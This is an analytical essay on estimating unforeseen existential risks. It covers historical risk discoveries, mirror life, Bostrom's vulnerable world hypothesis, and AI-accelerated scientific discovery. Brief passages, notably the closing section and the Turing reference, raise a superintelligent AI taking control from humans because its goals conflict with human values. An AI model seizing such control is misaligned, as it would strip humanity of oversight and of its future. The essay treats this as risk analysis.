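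The totals on Metaculus also conflict. According to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, the site's most active question on the subject gave human extinction before 2100 a 0.3% chance, while the Ragnarök series implied a 3.66% or 12.16% chance, depending on how the forecasts were combined, that the population would fall by more than 95%. A fall that large need not end in extinction, but it is hard to believe that extinction would follow as rarely as these figures imply. The post abandons aggregate forecasts and offers some "poorly-thought-out" estimates of existential catastrophe instead, with 50% for AI and 3% for unknown risks. The 3% is a rare direct estimate of unknown risks, like the two discussed earlier, and is close to Ord's, though the post's estimate for AI is five times his.

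### Totals as upper limits

Even without subtraction, an estimate of total risk sets an upper limit on unforeseen risk, because no part can exceed the whole. The superforecasters gave extinction from all causes a 1% chance by 2100, less than a third of Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks alone. Both estimates can be right, since Ord also counts permanent collapse and dystopia, and his century ends in 2120. But if both are right, most of Ord's unforeseen risk must come from disasters that leave thousands of people alive or happen after 2100.

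Humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries provides a firmer limit, though only on natural risks. It all but rules out a constant risk of 1% per century, but it is weak evidence against low rates. At 1 in 2,000 per century, for example, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.9995 to the power of 2,000, or about 37%. The limit also covers dangers that nobody has described, because a kind of stellar explosion unknown to astronomers could have killed people in the Stone Age just as easily as a known one.

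Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this reasoning to put an upper bound on the total natural risk, known and unknown. They concluded that the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year, and probably below 1 in 87,000, because *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million at the higher rate and about one in ten at the lower rate.

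Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the longer record of the genus *Homo* to put an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 per year on all natural risks combined, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. Ord puts the known natural risks at about 1 in 10,000, which leaves little room for unknown ones. His figure for unforeseen anthropogenic risks is about 290 times that limit.

Survivorship bias could distort limits inferred from humanity's own record because, as Bostrom pointed out, planets where everyone died have no observers left. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that this bias is unlikely to affect their limits, which are also consistent with the extinction rates of mammals and the usual lifespans of species closely related to humans. These comparisons help because the fossil record includes species that died out. If natural hazards were far more lethal than humanity's record suggests, other mammals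 should have gone extinct much faster.

Human survival is much weaker evidence about the risks of new technology. Some tournament teams forecast nuclear war using a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If something has not happened in *n* trials, its probability per trial is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 2,000 centuries without extinction, this gives a limit of 0.15% per century. For the 77 years between the first use of nuclear weapons and the tournament, it gives 3.9% per year, which is compatible with near-certain extinction within a century. For a technology that nobody has invented, *n* is zero and the rule gives no limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they offer no similar guarantee for risks that humanity's ancestors did not face.

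The limit on natural risk covers only extinction, but an existential catastrophe can also be a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Humanity had no civilisation for most of those 200,000 years. An unknown natural event that would have been harmless to hunter-gatherers might be disastrous for people who depend on electricity and long-distance trade.

### The doomsday argument and the Fermi paradox

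Some philosophers and scientists have tried to estimate total risk without listing its causes. *Ragnarök Question Series* (Besiroglu, 2018) mentions two such approaches in the background to its Metaculus question on total risk, the doomsday argument and the Fermi paradox. The doomsday argument treats a person alive today as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. That person has a 95% chance of not being among the first 5% of humans, so there is a 95% chance that total births will be less than 20 times the number so far. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations. One possible answer is that civilisations usually destroy themselves, perhaps through some technology that humanity has yet to discover.

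Few assessors base their totals on the doomsday argument or the silence of the universe. Critics of the doomsday argument question whether anyone should reason as a random draw from all humans, past and future. Some add that a person is more likely to exist if humanity has many members, which would exactly cancel the argument's effect. The silence of the universe may only mean that life rarely begins, in which case it is no evidence about what happens to civilisations. Neither argument leads directly to a risk for the next hundred years. The doomsday argument limits the number of future births, but those births could be spread over a few centuries or many millennia.

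We could not infer the unforeseen share from the doomsday argument even if the argument were sound. It raises the probability of early extinction regardless of the cause. Leslie used it to raise an initial estimate of extinction risk severalfold. If unforeseen dangers had made up a fifth of the initial estimate, they would also make up a fifth of the higher one.

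## Does the history of newly recognised dangers support a large allowance?

Estimates of total risk put only a loose limit on unforeseen anthropogenic risk, so most of the case for a large allowance rests on history. In Ord's thought experiment, the scientists of 1930 list the existential risks of the next hundred years and miss most of them, especially the anthropogenic ones. Physicists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. Ord dates the first serious scientific discussion of AI to the 1950s and the first genetic engineering to the 1960s. The idea that human activity could warm the planet goes back to 1896, but it gained little support before the 1960s.

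The list is imaginary, and a real one might have been better than Ord supposes. H. G. Wells had written about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) robots exterminate humanity. In a 1924 essay, Winston Churchill imagined a bomb the size of an orange that could destroy a township, and warned that laboratories were preparing diseases for use in war. A committee that had read all three could have listed nuclear weapons, deliberate pandemics and hostile machines. The scientific establishment would probably have thought these too fanciful to include, so Ord may well be right about its list. But in that case several of the missing dangers were unlisted rather than unforeseen, and the experiment is better evidence of what respectable lists leave out than of what nobody can imagine.

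The experiment also tests the 1930 list against Ord's own estimates rather than against events. The hundred years end in 2030, and so far none of the dangers missing from the list has destroyed humanity's potential. They could still have posed a risk, just as running a red light is risky even if the road is empty. The allowance the scientists should have made for unforeseen risks is therefore as hard to state now as it was in 1930.

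### When people recognised each danger

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that somebody should plot when people discovered each risk, to see whether humanity is running out of new risks to discover. He saw no particular sign of this. The table is a small version of that plot.

| Danger | Possible since | Recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact as a cause of mass extinction | Before humans existed | 1980 |
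| Ignition of the atmosphere by an atomic bomb | Never, as it turned out | 1942 |
| Ozone loss from CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 |
| Nuclear winter | 1945 at the earliest | 1982–83 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1960s or 1970s at the earliest | 1975 at the latest |
| AI that takes control from humans | 2020s or later | 1951 |
| Mirror life | Not yet possible | 1992 in passing, 2024 in detail |

Ozone loss is the best example of an unforeseen risk. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, and emissions had fallen to about a tenth of their peak by 2000, according to McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. This outcome was partly luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, later pointed out that bromine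 destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If manufacturers had used bromine compounds instead, there could have been a severe ozone hole over the whole planet in the 1970s, probably before anyone knew enough to explain it.

Nuclear winter is a similar but weaker case. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, causing crops to fail. Scientists described this mechanism in 1982 and 1983, almost forty years after the first bombs, but the true delay was shorter because the few bombs that existed in 1945 could not have made enough smoke. More importantly, people had feared since the 1940s that nuclear war might end humanity, and Ord thinks this fear was reasonable even though they had not found the right mechanism. Nuclear winter was therefore an omitted route. An assessor in 1960 who listed nuclear war separately and allowed for effects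 that nobody had worked out would not have needed to change the residual category in 1983.

Asteroids show that a newly recognised danger can add little to the total risk. Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed in 1980 that an impact had killed off the dinosaurs. Astronomers have since tracked about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and put the chance that one of that size will hit the Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. Even before anyone described this risk, humanity's long survival was evidence that it was low.

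AI and engineered pandemics have the highest estimates in Ord's table. A list of dangers from 1930 would have omitted both, but people had decades to think about them before they became serious. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering, long before anybody could have designed a pandemic. Ord's figure for unforeseen risks covers the whole century, so only some of the dangers it includes will still be unforeseen when they arrive. People may describe others in 2050 and perhaps deal with them by 2080.

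### Mirror life

Mirror life is the most striking recent addition to the list of recognised dangers. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all of these would be reversed. Such a bacterium could not evolve naturally, because evolution works in small steps and a cell with only a few reversed molecules would be crippled. But synthetic biologists might eventually build one from scratch.

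*Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024 by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. The paper argues that a mirror bacterium could live on nutrients that have no handedness, as common bacteria such as *E. coli* can. Immune systems might barely detect it, because they recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a reversed molecule does not fit the receptor. In soil and water, it would resist the viruses that normally kill bacteria, and many other predators. The 38 scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

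Most of them had begun as sceptics, and a few had wanted to build mirror life themselves. James Smith, who helped to coordinate the group, told 80,000 Hours that his doubts came from the base rate: when people say that some strange piece of science will end the world, it probably won't. He changed his mind largely because leading immunologists, ecologists and synthetic biologists had looked for a flaw in the analysis and not found one. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that the biologist Kevin Esvelt described the problem to the microbiologist David Relman over dinner in February 2022, hoping to hear that he had missed something, but Relman was troubled by it.

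There is some indirect experimental evidence. McCarty and Moorhouse report that mice injected with mirror proteins made no detectable antibodies, but did make them against the normal versions. Some children inherit a disorder that stops their cells from displaying fragments of bacterial protein to the immune system, a step that mirror proteins would probably also block. About three quarters die before the age of ten unless they receive a bone marrow transplant.

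Other scientists are less worried. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. One commenter on *Biological risk from the mirror world* put the chance that a mirror bacterium would be a meaningfully worse pathogen than its natural original below 1%, because the body can make antibodies against many kinds of unnatural substances. Smith answers this kind of objection by arguing that the body does not make many antibodies until its first line of defence is triggered, and mirror bacteria would probably fail to trigger it. His answer seems stronger, and the mouse results support it. Ellington's objection about survival in the wild is harder to settle, because the decisive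 experiment would be to build the organism.

As quoted in *The Inverted Bacteria That Experts Think Might Kill Everyone*, David Manheim, who has written one of the more detailed sceptical pieces, also moved from "effectively zero" to a probability in the high single digits or very low double digits. It is unclear which outcome this percentage refers to. If it meant an existential catastrophe this century, it would be at least twice Ord's estimate for all engineered pandemics.

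The response has been quick for a danger that may be decades away. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Two of the scientists behind the *Science* warning wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. In July 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) still reported no known group working on it. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible, and the Carnegie Endowment describes an international working group drafting policy recommendations.

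Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that the United States should publicly commit to not developing mirror life and seek joint restraint with China. They think waiting for signs of trouble would be a mistake, because there are few reliable early warnings and containment may be impossible once the first mirror organism exists. RAND, which published the strategy, followed it in November with *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, an introduction for officials new to the subject. All of this is still advice and voluntary restraint, which would not bind a laboratory that disagreed.

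### Was mirror life missing from the lists of 2020?

In the terms used here, mirror life was an unlisted risk in 2020. It has no line of its own in Ord's table, but two chemists at Purdue University, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, had described the danger in 1992. They wrote in a letter to *Science* that escaped mirror organisms would have "a built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". In 2010, *Wired* ran an article about mirror cells with "or Kill Us All" in the headline.

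Very few people had taken the danger of mirror life seriously, though, and an assessor would have had to know one of them to hear about it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that in 2019, the year before Ord's book came out, the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million together, to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Some of the scientists who received this funding now want no one to make such cells. Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, began supporting Esvelt's work on biosecurity, which included the risks of mirror life.

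Mirror life could count as an engineered pandemic on Ord's list if that category covers any disaster from an artificial microbe. But people could catch mirror bacteria from soil or plants as well as from each other, and the bacteria might do much of their damage by killing crops and wild species. Ord's reasons for his estimate also fit mirror life poorly. He told Wiblin and colleagues that engineered pandemics are so much more dangerous than natural ones because someone may be trying to cause mass destruction, and he thought little of the risk came from research accidents. A mirror bacterium might escape from the laboratory of a well-meaning scientist who only wanted to see whether it could be made.

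Mirror life was either an omitted route or an unlisted risk in 2020, depending on how broadly the pandemic line is read. Either way, the 2020 estimates probably left it out. This is better evidence for a generous allowance than the 1930 experiment, because the assessors were real specialists in existential risk and a serious candidate appeared in less than five years. It is still only one case, and nobody will know for some time how serious the danger is.

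### False alarms

Some listed dangers also turn out not to be real. For example, scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They thought this unlikely, and their calculations were right, although many of them had worried that the calculations missed something.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, physicists considered whether it might create a black hole or a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Published upper limits on the chance of disaster ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays constantly produce collisions of much higher energy without ill effects. Under mainstream theories of physics the risk is zero, though some alternative theories do not entirely rule out a disaster.

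Ord found that some other fears were less serious than they first seemed. One was that a runaway greenhouse effect might make the Earth like Venus, with boiling oceans and temperatures hundreds of degrees higher. A paper in *Nature* concluded that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause this. Ord then learned of a "moist greenhouse" effect that might add about 40°C. Scientists had not mentioned it when they ruled out the runaway effect. It is probably impossible too, though scientists are less sure. Another fear was that the loss of honeybees would ruin agriculture. According to one estimate, losing every pollinator would reduce global crop production by only 3 to 8%.

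Estimates of the danger from nuclear winter have moved in both directions. In 1986, three years after the first alarming results, the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported much milder cooling from a more detailed model and judged a global apocalypse extremely unlikely. Recent studies still conflict, so it would be wrong to count nuclear winter as a false alarm. A team led by Lili Xia estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. Another, led by Jon Reisner, found that a regional war would send much less soot into the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had assumed.

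We should expect a record full of false alarms even if people estimate new dangers sensibly, so these cases do not show that people exaggerate them. Suppose scientists give each of ten suspected dangers a 10% chance of being real. If one proves real and nine prove imaginary, the result matches their estimates. Showing exaggeration would require a record of the probabilities people gave at the time and of how many dangers were real, and nobody has one. The alarms that people still remember are also an unrepresentative sample, because many of the less plausible ones left no record.

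### Why do newer dangers look larger?

In Ord's table, newer risks tend to get higher estimates. Natural risks, which have always existed, get the lowest estimates. Nuclear war and climate change, products of the industrial age, get higher ones, and engineered pandemics and AI, whose technologies are still maturing, get the highest of all the named risks. If the trend continues, the next danger to be recognised could be worse than any of them.

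The trend is much clearer if the risks are ordered by when they became possible. It nearly disappears if they are ordered by when they were recognised, because scientists recognised the danger of asteroids after the dangers of nuclear weapons, AI and genetic engineering, yet asteroids have one of the lowest estimates in the table. An unknown danger that has existed for thousands of years, such as a rare kind of stellar explosion, should therefore not get a high estimate just because its discovery would be recent.

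One explanation is that more powerful technology creates greater dangers. A medieval king could not have killed everyone. The other is that people overestimate dangers they understand poorly. Someone who knew how violent an asteroid impact would be, but not how rarely impacts happen, might also have given asteroids a high probability. Humanity's survival for 2,000 centuries is evidence that the risk from asteroids is low, but there is no comparable record for AI.

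If the second explanation is right, a large allowance for unforeseen risks repeats the mistake in its most extreme form, since nobody understands an unforeseen danger at all. The estimates for named risks would also be too high, so correcting both might not change the unforeseen share of the total much.

One way to choose between the explanations is to see how estimates change as knowledge improves. If people inflate the risk of what they do not understand, study should usually lower the average estimate. Estimates of asteroid risk did fall with study, and Ord lowered his estimate of climate risk as scientists narrowed the range of likely warming. But closer study made ozone loss look worse, because the hole that British scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985 was far deeper than anyone had predicted. Most of those who studied mirror life also came to see it as more dangerous. The record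 is too mixed to show a general bias. The first explanation also has support that does not depend on anyone's estimates, since nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens plainly let people kill on a scale that was not possible before.

### From a count of dangers to a probability

The historical record is fairly strong evidence that people will keep recognising new dangers, but an estimate like 1 in 30 also depends on how often such dangers destroy civilisation. Suppose that five serious new dangers will appear in a century. If each has a 1 in 150 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the total risk is about 1 in 30. If each has a 1 in 5,000 chance, the total is about 1 in 1,000. History helps somewhat in estimating the number of new dangers, but for the probability that each causes a catastrophe, it shows only that none has done so yet. That is compatible with both probabilities, and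 anyone alive to read the record would have found the same.

Aird thinks that if humanity develops highly advanced AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology and gets through several more decades safely, people should lower their risk estimates for those technologies and for later ones, because they will have learned something about how well civilisation copes with powerful inventions in general. Lowering the estimates in 2070 would not show that the higher estimates of 2020 were foolish, and Aird thinks that no one should lower them now, before the evidence exists.

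This seems right, but the evidence would build up slowly. Suppose an assessor thinks that powerful new technologies all carry the same risk of existential catastrophe, and that this risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The assessor's estimate for the next technology is then 5.5%. The probability of surviving three such technologies is 0.9³, or 73%, if the risk is 10% each time, and 0.99³, or 97%, if it is 1%. By Bayes' theorem, surviving all three lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 43%, and the estimate for the fourth technology is 4.9%. After ten technologies without a catastrophe, the estimate for the eleventh would still be 3.5%.

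## Does faster discovery, including discovery by AI, create more unforeseen dangers?

Many of the dangers recognised since 1930 came from new inventions, so the number still to come may depend on how much people invent. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn. So far most of the balls have been white (beneficial), and some have been various shades of grey (moderately harmful, or mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but if somebody does, they won't be able to put it back, because people can't un-invent things.

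### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it is that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

This condition has three features. First, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few actors (the "apocalyptic residual") are willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

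Bostrom describes four ways for a technology to be a black ball. In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but nobody knew that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

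In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have strong incentives to use their destructive power. If navies had been able to track missile submarines easily during the Cold War, whichever side struck first might have escaped retaliation, and fear of being struck first could have started a war that neither side wanted. In a Type-2b vulnerability, very many people each gain by doing slight damage. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary economic activity might have led to 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C.

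A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk that turns an apparently sensible use of a technology into an accidental disaster. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter. He thinks the chance of this is negligible, but careful calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The yield was 15 megatons, because both lithium isotopes in the bomb contributed to the reaction and the scientists had assumed that only one would.

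None of this provides a probability estimate. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis doesn't specify a timeframe, so a black ball might be centuries away. Its threshold for harm is also much lower than existential catastrophe. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. And the black ball could be something people have already described, such as an engineered virus.

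To estimate unforeseen existential risk, an assessor would therefore need to make several more judgements. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the hypothesis is true, a 30% chance that people would then draw a black ball this century, a 50% chance that it would be one nobody has yet described, and a 40% chance that the devastation would be permanent. The product is 3%, close to Ord's 1 in 30. If the chance of permanent devastation were 4% instead, the product would be 0.3%. Bostrom's paper gives little basis for choosing between the two estimates.

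His claim that humanity has avoided black balls because "we have just been lucky" is also open to question. People have made a vast number of inventions without destroying civilisation, which is what we would expect if black balls were rare or did not exist. Physicists in 1933 could not have ruled out an easy nuclear bomb, but the laws of physics never allowed one, so the example does not show that they came close to drawing a black ball.

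The proposed remedies for the semi-anarchic condition might replace one existential risk with another. Bostrom argues that protection against every type of vulnerability would require both extremely effective policing, probably through constant surveillance, and strong global governance. He does not judge whether these would be desirable overall, and concedes that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. That would be an unrecoverable dystopia, which counts as an existential catastrophe on the definition used here.

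A milder remedy is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that this could work, because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs", and he thought that secrecy might last half a decade. Clancy (2024) quotes him in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* and replies that a delay of several years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform the world. But people can only delay a technology that they suspect of being dangerous. Bostrom accepts that the remedy makes no sense if the harm or benefit of every invention is a complete surprise. He suggests imagining that there are some clues beforehand, but there may be none for a danger that nobody has foreseen.

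### The urn as a calculation

The metaphor leads to a simple formula. If each of *n* discoveries independently has a chance *p* of causing an existential catastrophe, humanity survives all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The risk is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a century brings 1,000 discoveries that together carry Ord's 1 in 30 risk. Each discovery then has about a 1 in 29,500 chance of causing a catastrophe. Ten times as many discoveries would carry a risk of 1 − (29/30)^10, or about 29%. This result is the same whether we start from 1,000 discoveries or a million, but it depends heavily on the starting risk. Ord's range of 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 becomes 11% to 65%, while the Global Challenges figure of 0.1% becomes only 1%.

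The formula doesn't include time, so if people made the same 1,000 discoveries in ten years instead of a hundred, the total risk would still be 1 in 30, though the risk per year would rise from about 0.03% to 0.3%. In this model, faster discovery makes a century more dangerous only because people make more discoveries during it.

The 29% is also based on counting all of Ord's figure as risk from new discoveries, but part of it covers unknown dangers that are already possible. If those dangers account for half of the 1 in 30, and that half does not grow with the pace of discovery, the result falls to about 17%.

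The formula also assumes that discoveries are independent and equally dangerous, and that defences do not improve. The table shows what happens when each assumption is wrong. All the numbers are invented except 1 in 30, the starting risk, and 1 in 15, which would be the risk without people's efforts to respond if Ord had already halved his estimate to allow for them.

| Assumption | What is true instead | Risk from ten centuries' worth of discoveries |
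|---|---|---|
| All three hold | – | 29% |
| Independence | There is a 10% chance that every century's worth carries a 1 in 3 risk, and a 90% chance that none carries any | 10% |
| Independence | The danger comes from pairs of new discoveries | 97% |
| Equal danger | The risk halves with each century's worth | 7% |
| Equal danger | Every century's worth after the first is twice as risky | 48% |
| No better defences | New defences prevent half of the catastrophes | 15% |
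| No better defences | People have no time to respond, so each century's worth carries 1 in 15 | 50% |

The second row's 10% chance that the urn contains black balls is closest to the uncertainty Bostrom describes, because nobody knows whether it contains any. The risk from the first century's discoveries is still 1 in 30. But the total risk can never exceed 10%, because people can draw forever from an urn with no black balls. Each harmless century would also be evidence that the urn is safe.

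Interactions between discoveries have the opposite effect. Some dangers require more than one invention, and ten times as many discoveries make about a hundred times as many pairs. For example, a terrorist might need advances in both gene synthesis and AI to release an engineered virus. But most pairs consist of unrelated discoveries, so the 97% figure is an extreme case rather than a forecast.

Forecasters seem to expect the danger to increase over time, at least in biology. Clancy reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a genetically engineered pathogen a 0.25% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity by 2030, and a 1.5% chance by 2050. The period to 2050 is about three and a half times as long as the period to 2030, but the risk is six times as high.

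### A century of progress in a decade

The main reason to expect many more discoveries this century is AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. Once AI does as much research as humans do, total research effort would grow at close to AI's pace.

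Progress would not speed up in proportion, because researchers find the easy ideas first and often duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, so that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, and β at 2.4, so that progress gets harder as technology advances. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold and then grow by 40% a year, or about 620-fold in total over the decade. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human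 effort.

The argument's weak point is that research also needs experiments, and a drug trial takes time however clever its designers are. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore raise the required increase to 10,000-fold. That figure is an assumption, but the increase in their conservative scenario is a thousand times larger. They expect the largest gains in fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and smaller gains in particle physics and drug development.

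Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that AI improving itself would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, though he found one credible. His median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of scientific progress was 2038, and he could not rule out that it would arrive within nine months. If one century's worth of discoveries carries a risk of 1 in 30 in the urn model, a century at double the pace would carry a risk of about 6.6%.

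MacAskill and Moorhouse describe many dangers that such a period might bring, including swarms of insect-sized drones, vastly larger nuclear arsenals and mirror bacteria. They say that their list is incomplete, that it omits technologies nobody has imagined, "which might be most of them", and that new concepts are even harder to predict. They give no probability for any of this. They think the annual risk of global catastrophe would be significantly higher for many years, but they do not claim that fast progress is worse overall than the same progress at the usual speed.

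Their main worry is that people and institutions would not speed up along with technology. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

The ozone layer is a better example for dangers that nobody has foreseen. Thirteen years passed between the discovery that CFCs could destroy ozone and the agreement to limit them. If diplomacy took just as long while invention moved ten times faster, 130 years' worth of new technology would arrive before governments had dealt with that one problem. The best reason to think that speed itself adds to the total risk is that it makes each discovery more dangerous, by leaving people less time to notice the danger and respond.

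### When a trusted assumption falls

Mathematics and computer science have sped up first, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expected. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. The company said the effort had begun on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A dispute over unpublished research by outside mathematicians makes it harder to tell how much of the work was done in those few days.

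The following month, OpenAI published a computer-checked refutation, found by its AI, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that computer scientists had relied on for nearly thirty years. The hypothesis concerns puzzles with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number.

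Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method could avoid this exponential growth, according to 许 (2026) in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, an article for China Science Daily. Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the proposal was about the worst case, so some puzzles could still be easy. The refutation is a method that avoids exponential growth even in the worst case. OpenAI checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

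The result is not catastrophic and has no practical use so far. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every setting on any puzzle small enough to fit in a computer's memory. The result does affect theory, because computer scientists had shown that many other problems are hard if the hypothesis is true. They can no longer rely on that work to conclude that those problems are hard.

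A discovery like this would be more worrying if people's safety depended on the assumption it overturned. 许 points out that many practical problems, including some in cryptography, can be translated into puzzles of this kind. A method that was fast on puzzles of ordinary size could have threatened the security of communications with very little warning. Mathematicians had not proved the hypothesis, so its failure does not mean that well-tested facts about physics or biology are equally uncertain. It does show that experts can widely agree on something for decades before a single announcement ends that agreement.

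Keeping such a discovery secret might not have helped for long, because Anthropic also produced a refutation, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). Bostrom similarly argues that even if one group hid the method for making his easy nuclear bomb, others would eventually find it.

Understanding also lagged behind discovery. OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand, check and publish the result, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo told 许 that the first version was completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before publication. They plan to meet again in 2027 and to produce a proof that people can read in full. Such a delay is harmless for a theorem, but if the discovery were a dangerous technology, people could use it before they knew what else it made possible.

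An earlier result suggests that some discoveries remain unmade only because nobody looks for them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem. The problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true. The model used known tools where they had not been applied before. If some dangerous inventions are also within reach of known methods, AI could uncover them without a major scientific advance, though it could also uncover the warning signs.

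### Defence, safe AI and the length of the dangerous period

AI could create dangers, but it could also help people foresee them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to make better forecasts than people do and to improve political decisions. They also recommend defences such as ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems to detect new pathogens. Some of these would work against pathogens that nobody has thought of, so they would reduce unforeseen risks.

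But defence may be slower than discovery, even if AI speeds up both. An AI might design a pathogen in a data centre, but protecting people from it would mean manufacturing equipment and installing it in millions of buildings. The order in which technologies arrive also matters. Clancy imagines a philanthropist whose grants speed up ordinary science and so bring forward a new bioweapon. If AI would soon have provided a defence anyway, the grants cause deaths that a delay would have prevented.

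A more ambitious reply is that AI matters more than all unknown dangers combined. If Ord is right that humans control their future through their intelligence, a superintelligent AI could take that control from them. If its goals conflicted with human values, humanity might lose its future regardless of other dangers. If the AI shared human values, it could foresee and prevent nearly every other catastrophe. On this view, the unforeseen dangers that matter are mostly those that arrive before superintelligence.

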